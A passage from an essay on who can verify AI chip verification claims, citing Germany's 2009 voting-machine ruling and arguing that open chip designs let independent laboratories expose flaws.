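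Ordinary citizens still could not check anything for themselves. In 2009, Germany's constitutional court ruled against the country's voting machines because voters without technical knowledge could not check the essential steps of the count. Paper ballots meet that standard because anyone can watch officials count them. No AI chip design would meet it. Neither would a mathematical proof that a laptop can check in seconds, since few people could say what the proof establishes or whether the checking program works as claimed.

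For nearly everyone, technical verification means trusting experts. How bad this is depends on which experts, and how many. If only Nvidia's engineers can examine a chip, the public depends on one company. If the design is open and anyone can buy the chip, the public needs only one competent laboratory anywhere in the world to find a flaw and publish it. Laboratories in rival countries would have a strong incentive to expose each other's mistakes.

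People without expertise can also judge a claim that a device is broken more easily than a claim that it is sound. A researcher who says she can forge a chip's reports can demonstrate this in public by making the chip report that it is running a program when everyone present can see that it is not. Nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a chip has no flaws. The public can only see that many capable people have looked for flaws without finding any, and decide how much confidence that gives them.
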